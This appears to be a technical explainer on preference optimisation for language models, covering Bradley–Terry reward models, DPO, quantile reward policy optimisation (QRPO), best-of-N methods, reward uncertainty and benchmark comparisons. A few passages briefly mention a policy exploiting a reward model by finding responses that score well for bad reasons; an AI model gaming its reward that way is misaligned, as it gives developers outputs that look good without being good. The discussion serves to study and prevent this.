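# Quantile-based rewards in preference optimisation, and how alignment methods treat uncertainty about reward

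## How preferences become a training signal, and where uncertainty enters

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which responses are better than others. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one, developers also collect comparisons and train the model on those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some versions use no reinforcement learning and some of the feedback now comes from AI models.

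Human preference judgements are noisy because people disagree and sometimes click the wrong button, and nobody can collect enough comparisons to cover everything a model might write. Most methods still reduce these judgements to one number per response, called a reward. Quantile-based methods replace the raw score with the response's rank among other responses to the same prompt. Related methods predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. Both approaches modify a standard method that starts from a single comparison.

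### From one comparison to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l make up one complete training example. The example doesn't show how much better the preferred response was, or whether the annotator chose it for the right name, the caveat, the length or some other reason.

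To get from such pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

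Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. For each pair in the dataset, they run the network on both responses, subtract the loser's score from the winner's, and compute the logistic regression loss, −log σ(difference). The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if the winner is behind by 2. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

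Because only differences between rewards enter the loss, the scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, and the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, and that they also imply the same best policy under the training objective described below. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the preference data give no basis for comparing it with a 3.2 on another prompt. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero.

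A single reward number also has to reflect many things at once. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists several, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, plus the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. The usual justification for a single number is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that preferences obeying a few consistency axioms can be summarised in one utility function. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. That seems too strong for a question like the one about the president, where most people would reach the same verdict for much the same reason. The argument is more persuasive for Lambert's own example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading models of early 2025, because no fact settles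 which is better.

### Training towards the score

A policy here is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y when given the prompt. The formulas omit the prompt, x, because it is fixed from this point on. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

The obvious plan is to change π until its average reward is as high as possible. This goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on text somewhat like the text in its training data, and a policy that strays far enough will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore charge for straying. The KL-regularised objective is to maximise

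(average of r(y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as π puts more weight on responses that were improbable under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. A large β keeps the model near the reference policy, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The classic algorithm for optimising this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, adjusts the policy a little and repeats. PPO works, but it needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings.

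For a fixed reward function, the best possible policy has an exact formula, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Write the objective as a single average over responses drawn from π:

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −β log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets looks like a policy, except that its values do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

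Substituting this back turns the objective into −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

A prompt with only three possible responses might have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, so Z = 2.79 and the new probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β raises the probability of the best response to 0.80.

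### The constant that nobody can compute directly

The partition function Z is easy to compute when there are three responses. For a real language model, it is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and computing Z would require a probability and a reward for each.

Sampling looks like the way out. Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so in principle one can draw some, score them and take the mean. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that this needs nothing but the rewards, and then show why it fails anyway. Take ten sampled responses with these scores:

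−1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.6, 7.0

With β = 1, the estimate of Z is 113, and the last response alone supplies 97% of it. Without that response, the other nine would have given 3.7. The exponential puts nearly all the weight on rare high scores, so the estimate depends on whether the sample includes one. Smaller values of β make this far worse. For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples, because the average then depends mostly on rewards near 10, which are ten standard deviations above the mean and practically never occur.

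Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets round the problem by never needing Z. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for π* and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Every response to the same prompt has the same β log Z, so subtracting one response's reward from another's removes it:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β [ log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ]

In the three-response example with β = 1, the log-ratios of the last two responses are 0.97 and −0.03. They differ by exactly 1, as their rewards do, because Z cancels. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in rewards, so the right-hand side can replace that difference in the model. The loss for one pair is then −log σ of the right-hand side, with the policy in training in place of π*. A developer can minimise this loss on a fixed dataset of pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling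 during training.

Each step of DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried training without this weighting, the model's summaries of forum posts repeated the word "when" over and over. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues, and the method spread quickly.

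Liu and colleagues note that DPO, which builds the reward model into the policy, still assumes one hidden reward per response and a Bradley–Terry link between rewards and choices. They consider a separate reward model better when data are scarce or the assumptions may be wrong. Subtracting one reward from the other also removes information about whether the preferred answer was any good, since a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones can produce the same difference. This is Matrenok and colleagues' main objection to pairwise methods.

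### Scores and ranks

The cumulative distribution function (CDF), written F(s), gives the share of scores at or below any value s. For the ten scores above, F(1.1) = 0.6, because six of them are 1.1 or lower. F(2.0) = 0.8, although no response scored exactly 2.0, and F(7.0) = 1.

A quantile goes in the opposite direction, from a share to a score. The 0.9 quantile of the list is 2.6, the lowest score with at least nine-tenths of the list at or below it. The 0.5 quantile is 0.8. Work on preference optimisation uses the term a little loosely, since a "quantile reward" is the share rather than the score. It is the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the given response.

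Changing the 7.0 to 70 raises the mean of the list from 1.37 to 7.67, but the CDF at the top response stays at 1. The CDF also discards the size of the gaps between scores, rising by the same 0.1 from 2.6 to 7.0 as from 1.5 to 1.9. This helps if the 7.0 is a reward model's mistake but loses useful information if the answer is superb, and it is impossible to tell which from the list alone.

### Four reasons why rewards spread out

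Reward "uncertainty" can mean several things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Rewards vary because responses differ in quality, people judge them differently, the reward model has too little data, and some labels are wrong.

Variation in quality is the simplest of the four kinds of spread. If the reference policy generates ten answers, some will be better than others, as the scores from −1.2 to 7.0 show. This spread need not involve uncertainty, since a perfectly informed judge would also score a bad answer below a good one. It is the only one of the four that ordinary reward scores can represent, but only across several responses, since each response gets one score.

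Researchers use two terms from statistics to describe the spread that remains when the response is held fixed. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), gives the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce.

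Disagreement between people is aleatoric. If five people score a response 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 on a five-point scale, the average is 3. If five people all give another response a 3, the average is also 3. Recruiting five hundred more raters would make both averages more precise, but the averages still wouldn't show that people disagree about the first response and agree about the second.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagree in two public datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Leaving out pairs on which every annotator had at most a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that they read by hand, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt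 that allowed several readings. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person, and preferring either response is not an error. Yet the original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, which makes sense only if disagreement is noise.

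The Bradley–Terry model partly accounts for disagreement among annotators. If they split evenly between two responses and every vote stays in the dataset, the best-fitting reward gap is zero. But the gap is also zero when everyone finds the responses equally good, so the model can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. It assumes, as Liu and colleagues put it, that all annotators share a single preference mechanism. One common fix gives each annotator a reliability parameter that scales the reward gap. This allows for careless annotators, but not for careful annotators with different preferences.

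Fitted reward models do not represent disagreement between annotators very well. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined ratings. The average gap between its scores for two responses was nearly as large when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses (1.34 points) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57 points). The gap was 0.86 points when most annotators called a tie.

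Epistemic uncertainty concerns the reward model rather than the people whose preferences it learns. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, so the models differed only because of randomness in training. When all ten scored the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman, the scores varied widely. Public disagreement is an unlikely cause, since nobody disputes that Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation to the randomness of brief training runs and the small size of preference datasets, which typically contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, far less data than language models learn from.

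Some of that variation may matter less than it seems to, because preference data do not determine where zero falls on the reward scale. Two reward models can give the Superman answer very different scores and still agree on every comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, adds a training term that pulls scores towards zero, because otherwise the spread across a group of models may reflect arbitrary offsets. Disagreement among models about the difference between two responses' scores would be better evidence of ignorance than disagreement about a single response's score.

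Training a policy on uncertain reward estimates can still make it worse. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem of three possible responses. The worst response has the least certain reward estimate, so it sometimes appears to be the best. In 39% of 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, a policy that treated the estimates as exact ended up worse than its starting point, a uniform choice among the three.

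A single score cannot express this kind of uncertainty. An answer whose reward is surely 2 and an answer whose reward might be anything from −3 to 7 can both receive a 2. Measuring the uncertainty usually requires an ensemble of several reward models, whose disagreement serves as the estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by computing one standard deviation across an ensemble of networks that estimate the value of an action, and another across several annotators' scores for that action. *RewardUQ* makes the same distinction between reward models that output a mean and a variance, which capture aleatoric uncertainty, and ensembles, which capture epistemic uncertainty.

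Neither measurement is designed to detect the last source of spread, labels recorded the wrong way round. For example, an annotator reads both answers about the South African president, prefers the one that names Ramaphosa, and clicks on the other. The flip rate, ε, is the probability of such a reversal. Ensembles detect flips poorly, because ten reward models trained on the same wrong labels may well agree. The spread across annotators includes flips but doesn't separate them from honest disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls both "label noise", though it also notes that one user may value a detailed answer that another finds too verbose.

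Separating the two usually means asking annotators for their reasons or reading the examples one by one, and even then the results are unreliable. When three members of Zhang's team independently classified the causes of the same 100 disagreements, their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The labels alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about the president, and the dataset records 90 votes for Ramaphosa and 10 for Zuma. Perhaps ten people preferred the short answer, or perhaps all 100 preferred the correct one and ten votes were recorded backwards. In either case, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those votes gives the same reward gap between the answers, about 2.2.

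## Replacing a reward score with its rank

DPO needs two responses for every training example because it cancels the partition function Z by subtracting one response's reward from the other's. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) learns from one response at a time. Matrenok and colleagues use the fact that Z depends only on the distribution of the reference policy's scores. Replacing each score with its rank makes that distribution the same for every prompt, which gives Z a one-line formula.

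### A constant with a formula

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's scores. The moment generating function of a random quantity r, written M(t), is the average of exp(t·r), so Z is M(1/β).

Textbooks give M for all the common distributions. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gives

Z = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

A developer who trusted this assumption could estimate μ and σ from a few dozen responses, but a small error in σ can cause a large error in β log Z. With β = 0.1, taking σ to be 1 when it is really 1.1 makes β log Z too low by 1.05, which is about the typical gap between two responses' scores.

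Estimating Z directly from samples is worse. The figure of 10^40 samples comes from a formula for the error. With n samples of normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of the estimate of log Z is about √((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n). If σ = 1 and β = 0.1, this doesn't fall to 1 until n reaches exp(100), which is closer to 10^43, though both numbers are impractical. With a realistic number of samples, the estimate is usually too low. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.5, which puts the estimate of β log Z near 1.3, while the true value is 5.

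QRPO changes the reward instead, replacing r(y) with the quantile reward q(y), the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. If scores are continuous, so that ties practically never happen, the reference policy's own responses have quantile rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reason is almost circular. A response has a q of 0.3 or less if it falls in the bottom 30% of the reference policy's responses, and 30% of them do. This is true for any prompt, reward model or reference policy. The average of exp(q/β) is then an easy integral:

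Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is about 0.77, whatever the prompt.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(q/β)/Z. For β = 0.1, this factor is about 10 for the top response, 3.7 for a response at the 0.9 quantile and 0.07 for a median response. Responses above q = 0.77 become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The largest possible factor, exp(1/β)/Z, is about 1/β. Raw scores have no such limit. If the ten scores from −1.2 to 7.0 were the only possible scores and equally likely, a policy optimised for them with β = 0.1 would write the 7.0 response almost every time.

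### Fitting one response at a time

Solving the formula for the optimal policy π* for the reward, as DPO does, gives

q(y) − β log Z = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y))

Everything on the left is now an ordinary number, so there is no need to subtract a second response. QRPO trains the policy π to match it, with a squared loss:

loss = [ q(y) − β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]²

The whole procedure has five steps:

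1. Collect prompts with at least one response each. The responses can come from people, another model or the reference policy, and they don't need to form pairs.
2. Score each response with the reward model, and record its probability under the reference policy.
3. For each prompt, sample n further responses from the reference policy and score those too. Their scores are the reference rewards.
4. Estimate q for each training response as the share of its prompt's reference rewards that are no higher than its own score.
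5. Starting from the reference policy, minimise the loss by gradient descent.

The compute-heavy sampling and scoring happen once, before training, and any number of training runs can reuse the results. The reference responses need to be fair samples of the policy, so Matrenok and colleagues drew them at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In early experiments, lower temperatures made the reference rewards less varied and the trained models worse.

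Suppose the ten scores are the reference rewards for a prompt, and a training response to that prompt scores 2.0. Eight of the ten are no higher, so q is 0.8. That is slightly above the threshold of 0.77, so the policy should make the response 1.35 times as likely as before. If a response scores 0.5, only four of the ten are no higher, so q is 0.4 and the response's probability should fall to 2.5% of what it was. If two responses to the same prompt are both excellent, QRPO would raise the probability of each, whereas DPO would treat one of them as the loser.

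The threshold rises as β falls. It is about 0.95 for β = 0.01 and 0.99 for β = 0.001, so if the training responses come from the reference policy, only the top 5% or 1% become more likely. This explains why the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses often fall together in DPO-style training. Matrenok and colleagues tracked both on a preference dataset where the average q was about 0.91 for preferred responses and 0.45 for rejected ones. With β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With β at 0.01 or below, both became less likely, as expected from the thresholds.

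### The link with best-of-N sampling

Researchers began using ranks as rewards while trying to imitate a much simpler technique, best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the best. This works very well but multiplies the compute needed for every answer by N. In July 2024, *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024), whose method is called vBoN, separately introduced ways of training a model to produce such answers in one attempt.

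Both groups first worked out how likely best-of-N sampling is to return a given response y. Any of the N draws could produce y, and the other N − 1 must all score no higher, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Ignoring ties, best-of-N therefore multiplies the reference probability of y by N·q^(N−1). The optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective takes the same form when the reward is log q and β = 1/(N − 1), because exp(log q/β) is then q^(N−1) and Z is 1/N. So best-of-N sampling is exactly optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of the rank, and choosing N sets β.

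QRPO uses q where BOND and vBoN use log q. Near the top of the range the two are almost the same, apart from a constant, and Matrenok and colleagues read QRPO's optimal policy as an approximation to best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. For β = 0.1, that is best-of-11. The multipliers are:

| Rank q | QRPO, β = 0.1 | Best-of-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
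| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

By the reward model's scores, a response from QRPO's optimal policy would beat a random response from the reference policy 90% of the time, and a best-of-11 response would do so 92% of the time. The two methods differ mostly in how they treat bad responses, which best-of-11 almost eliminates. Sessa and colleagues note that the logarithm discourages bad responses more than it encourages good ones, and they conjecture that this makes the reward model harder to exploit.

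BOND and vBoN differ from QRPO more in how they train. Both sample from the policy as it learns and adjust it after each batch, as PPO does. These updates don't need Z, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change their average direction. They do require continual sampling, which Sessa and colleagues tried to limit in J-BOND, their practical version of BOND. J-BOND compares each new response with only two others, sampled from a slowly updated copy of the policy. A response that scores below both gets a reward of −log 16, about −2.8, and any other response gets 0. This gives a median response the right reward on average, since it scores below both others a quarter of the time and −log 16 / 4 = log 0.5. J-BOND barely separates good responses from excellent ones, because both nearly always get 0. Google DeepMind still used it to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

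Amini and colleagues tested vBoN by fine-tuning a small model to write positive film reviews, varying how far each method let the model move from its starting point. vBoN produced half of the results that no other fine-tuning run beat on both win rate and KL divergence, while DPO produced 42% and PPO 4%.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *InfAlign* that the average of the plain rank q over a policy's responses is its win rate against the reference policy. Azar and colleagues had already proposed maximising this win rate, minus the KL penalty, in 2023 as the objective for IPO, a relative of DPO that learns from pairs. So QRPO's ideal policy was not new either. The new part is computing Z exactly and using it in a regression on single responses, which lets developers train on a fixed dataset and still use the reward model's score for each response.

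### Other functions of the rank

A developer who wants some other shape of reward can apply a function f to q. As long as the integral is finite, the constant is still easy to get:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt

For f(q) = log q, Z is β/(β + 1), which corresponds to 1/N in best-of-N sampling. For f(q) = √q, Z is 2β[β + (1 − β)exp(1/β)]. If no formula exists, a computer can evaluate the integral numerically. Using the inverse of the normal CDF as f turns the ranks back into normally distributed rewards, with Z = exp(1/(2β²)). This recovers the bell curve that is hard to handle with raw scores, but a response that beats all n reference responses has an estimated q of 1, where the inverse normal CDF is infinite.

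Matrenok and colleagues prove that for small β, the choice of f has little effect on the optimal policy once β is rescaled to match the slope of f at q = 1. This holds if f is smooth and increasing, with a finite value and a non-zero slope at q = 1. The optimal policy then puts nearly all its probability on responses with q very close to 1, and any smooth curve is almost a straight line over that short range. For example, q² has a slope of 2 at q = 1, so it needs twice the β that q does. With this rescaling, the KL divergence between the optimal policies for two such functions shrinks at least in proportion to β. The divergence between QRPO with β = 0.1 and best-of-11 is about 0.035, while each policy's divergence from the reference policy is at least 1.3.

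The proof concerns optimal policies, and real training stops well short of them. In preliminary experiments, log q did slightly worse than plain q.

The best choice of f can also depend on how the trained model will be used. Balashankar and colleagues considered a developer who will run best-of-4 sampling on the finished model, and one who expects attackers to try a harmful request several times and keep the worst answer. Neither q nor log q is ideal for these cases. In simulations, exp(10q) worked well for the first developer, and functions such as −exp(−10q), which is steepest at the bottom of the range, did better for the second. They then trained PaLM 2 models with PPO on rewards of this kind. Compared with the best competing method, this training raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summarisation, and the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5% for harmlessness.

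### How many reference rewards are enough

QRPO has an exact Z but only an estimate of q. Each reference reward is either no higher than the response's score or higher, with probabilities q and 1 − q, so the estimate behaves like a poll of n people. Its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n):

| True rank q | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
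| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

These errors grow when converted into probabilities. The target for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is q/β − log Z, so any error in q is divided by β. For β = 0.1 and a true rank of 0.9, the error in the target is 0.67 with twenty reference rewards, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 2. The factor is 5.6 with three reference rewards and 20 with one. A single reference reward can only give an estimated rank of 0 or 1, so the target is either ten times the response's probability under π_ref or about one two-thousandth of it, when the correct target is 3.7 times that probability.

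The errors partly cancel because the estimate of q is right on average and the target is linear in q. A network that learns from thousands of similar prompts should therefore end up near the right value. Averaging doesn't remove the error with log q because, as Amini and colleagues note, the logarithm of an estimated share is too low on average. They also count only reference responses that score strictly lower, so a response that beats none of its samples gets a reward of minus infinity.

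Researchers have used very different numbers of reference responses per prompt. Balashankar and colleagues used 100. According to the bound they cite, this keeps the error in estimated rank below 0.14 for all responses to a prompt simultaneously, with 95% confidence. Amini and colleagues used a statistical test on 5,000 prompts to compare estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 600. With five samples, the test detected a different distribution for only 6% of prompts, and with 250 samples, it found no differences. This is limited evidence that small samples suffice, because a test on five samples can detect only very large differences. In their training runs, which are more informative, more samples generally gave better results, but 32 were competitive with much larger numbers and took ten minutes to prepare on one GPU.

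Matrenok and colleagues used far fewer reference rewards per prompt: one for the chat dataset Magpie-Air, three for another chat dataset, UltraFeedback, and twenty for coding problems. Performance improved steadily with more reference rewards when the reference policy had generated the training responses, but when a stronger model had generated them, as in Magpie-Air, one or three did nearly as well as many. This fits the formula, since good responses have ranks close to 1, where q(1 − q) is small.

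But the Magpie-Air runs also used values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003, and at these values QRPO is hardly fitting the optimal policy. At the start of training with the largest value, 0.003, a response that beats its one reference sample is only 0.017 below its target, while a response that loses is 0.98 above it. The push on the loser is more than fifty times as strong, and its target probability is about e^328 times smaller than its starting probability, which no training run will reach. In effect, the model learns to avoid responses that lost to a random sample from the reference policy. Matrenok and colleagues similarly say that using a small β relies on the network to generalise, so that lowering the probability of poor responses raises that of better ones. Their best chat results came from β = 0.0003, but they also saw models improve quickly under such settings and then deteriorate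 sharply. They recommend a larger β for large training pipelines that have to preserve many abilities.

At least one family of released models has been aligned with QRPO. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on these open models from Switzerland, describes using ten reference responses per prompt, which also served as training data. For the next generation, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists DPO at the alignment stage instead.

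### Ties

The formula for Z assumes that no two responses share a score. This is nearly true of a reward model, which outputs a long decimal, but not of a pass-or-fail check. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers to a maths problem are right. A wrong answer scores at least as high as 70% of the reference answers, so its q is 0.7, and a right answer has a q of 1. With β = 0.1, the usual formula would multiply the probability of right answers by 10 and that of wrong answers by 0.5, so the new probabilities would add up to 3.35 instead of 1.

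The remedy is to go back to the definition and average exp(q/β) over the values that actually occur:

Z = 0.7 · exp(7) + 0.3 · exp(10) ≈ 7,376

Now right answers become 3 times as likely and wrong ones fall to 0.15 of their former probability, so the probabilities add up to 1. The developer has to estimate the 30% from samples for each prompt, but counting right answers is much easier than estimating the average of an exponential. Matrenok and colleagues recommend this version if there are fewer than about ten possible scores, though they derived it without testing it. In their coding experiments, they scored each program by the share of roughly a hundred tests it passed, partly so that they could treat the score as continuous. Treating it as continuous may still be a poor approximation for very easy or very hard problems, where most programs pass every test or none.

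The extreme case is a problem that the reference policy always gets wrong. All responses tie, so each has a q of 1, and the continuous formula would assign each one ten times its reference probability. With the correct Z, exp(1/β), the probabilities don't change. Balashankar and colleagues instead count each tie as half a win, which gives every response a q of 0.5 here. Sessa and colleagues derive an exact correction for best-of-N, but left it out because they found that it made little difference in practice.

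### What a rank leaves out

Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order also preserves their ranks. Using ranks therefore lets a developer switch reward models without finding a new β. It also stops a reward model from favouring prompts on which its scores are more spread out. Such differences in spread are common. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relationship between score and rank varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

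Replacing scores with ranks discards the size of quality gaps. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the reference policy's answers all say Paris and differ only in punctuation, with scores between 1.50 and 1.53. With raw scores and β = 0.1, training would raise the probability of the best answer relative to the worst by a factor of at most 1.35. With ranks, the factor between the top and bottom of the range is about 22,000, the same as on a prompt where some answers are superb and others dangerous. Balashankar and colleagues prove more generally that, with continuous scores, the optimal policy's win rate and its KL divergence from the reference policy don't depend on the reward model or the reference policy. For QRPO with β = 0.1, the divergence is 1.3 on every prompt, even when the answers are almost equally good. Changing f doesn't restore the gap sizes, because the same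 f applies to every prompt.

A rank also can't show that all the responses are bad. If someone asks for the safe dose of a medicine and every answer the reference policy gives is wrong, one of the wrong answers still ranks highest, and QRPO makes it ten times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as learning from absolute rewards, which is true in that each response gets its own target, but the scale is relative to the reference policy. Ordinary reward models are not much better, since the zero point of their scores is arbitrary and doesn't affect the best policy. Losing the absolute score matters more for rewards with a meaningful zero, such as the share of tests a program passes. The best result might be passing 10% of the tests on one problem and all of them on another, and both would get a q of 1.

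At the other end of the scale, a policy that beats nearly everything the reference policy writes has little left to learn from, because all its responses have ranks close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest making the improved policy the new reference policy and starting again, as many training pipelines already do. They show that two rounds of training with the same β lead to the same optimal policy as one round with β/2, but their proof keeps the reward fixed. If the developer recomputes the ranks against each new reference policy, the gains from each round multiply. Sessa and colleagues rely on the same effect in BOND, where taking the best of N responses from a policy that already imitates best-of-N amounts to best-of-N². For QRPO with β = 0.1, two rounds with recomputed ranks would make the best response 100 times as likely as under the original reference policy, compared with 20 times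 for a single round with β = 0.05.

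## How quantile rewards compare with DPO in practice

Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO against DPO, REBEL and SimPO, training 225 models with each method. Like DPO, REBEL learns from pairs of responses and cancels Z by subtraction, but it also uses the size of the reward gap. Its squared loss trains the policy to make β times the difference between the two responses' log(π/π_ref) match the difference between their rewards. SimPO has a loss like DPO's but no reference policy. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token, which is meant to discourage needlessly long answers, and it requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a fixed margin.

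### The experiments

Training started from two chat models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The Magpie-Air dataset has 98,000 training prompts, with answers from a stronger Llama model. Each of its pairs consists of the best and worst of five answers according to the reward model ArmoRM. The UltraFeedback dataset has about 61,000 prompts. Its answers come from many models and vary widely in quality, and GPT-4 rated them.

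For each combination of model and dataset, every method had 54 training runs across three learning rates, three values of β and six ways of preparing the data. Half of the runs began with extra supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred answers. The training responses were the dataset's own, the best and worst of six samples from the starting model, or two chosen at random from those six. That makes 216 runs per method, plus nine for coding. Matrenok and colleagues then picked the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and reported its scores on another. Every method used the same number of responses, though QRPO treated the two in a pair as separate examples.

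This design is fairer than usual. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the original SimPO experiments tried four times as many settings for SimPO as for DPO. The design's main weakness is that each setting was trained only once, so the error bars reflect randomness in sampling and judging the finished model's answers but not randomness in training. The search ranges may also have been too narrow. On Llama, the selected DPO runs used the smallest β in the search range, 0.01, and an even smaller one might have done better. The same is true of QRPO on Magpie-Air, where the selected Llama run used the minimum of 0.0003.

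### Results on chat

AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. The table gives the length-controlled win rate in per cent, with the raw one in brackets:

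| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 (10.8) | 18.1 (10.8) | 27.6 (21.6) | 27.6 (21.6) |
| QRPO | 50.6 (56.5) | 49.8 (65.6) | 44.4 (46.6) | 38.8 (36.7) |
| SimPO | 49.2 (49.6) | 47.0 (39.2) | 44.0 (49.9) | 38.8 (34.8) |
| DPO | 47.7 (53.7) | 39.4 (34.3) | 42.1 (49.8) | 38.8 (39.0) |
| REBEL | 46.3 (45.5) | 39.5 (37.8) | 40.7 (46.5) | 31.5 (35.5) |

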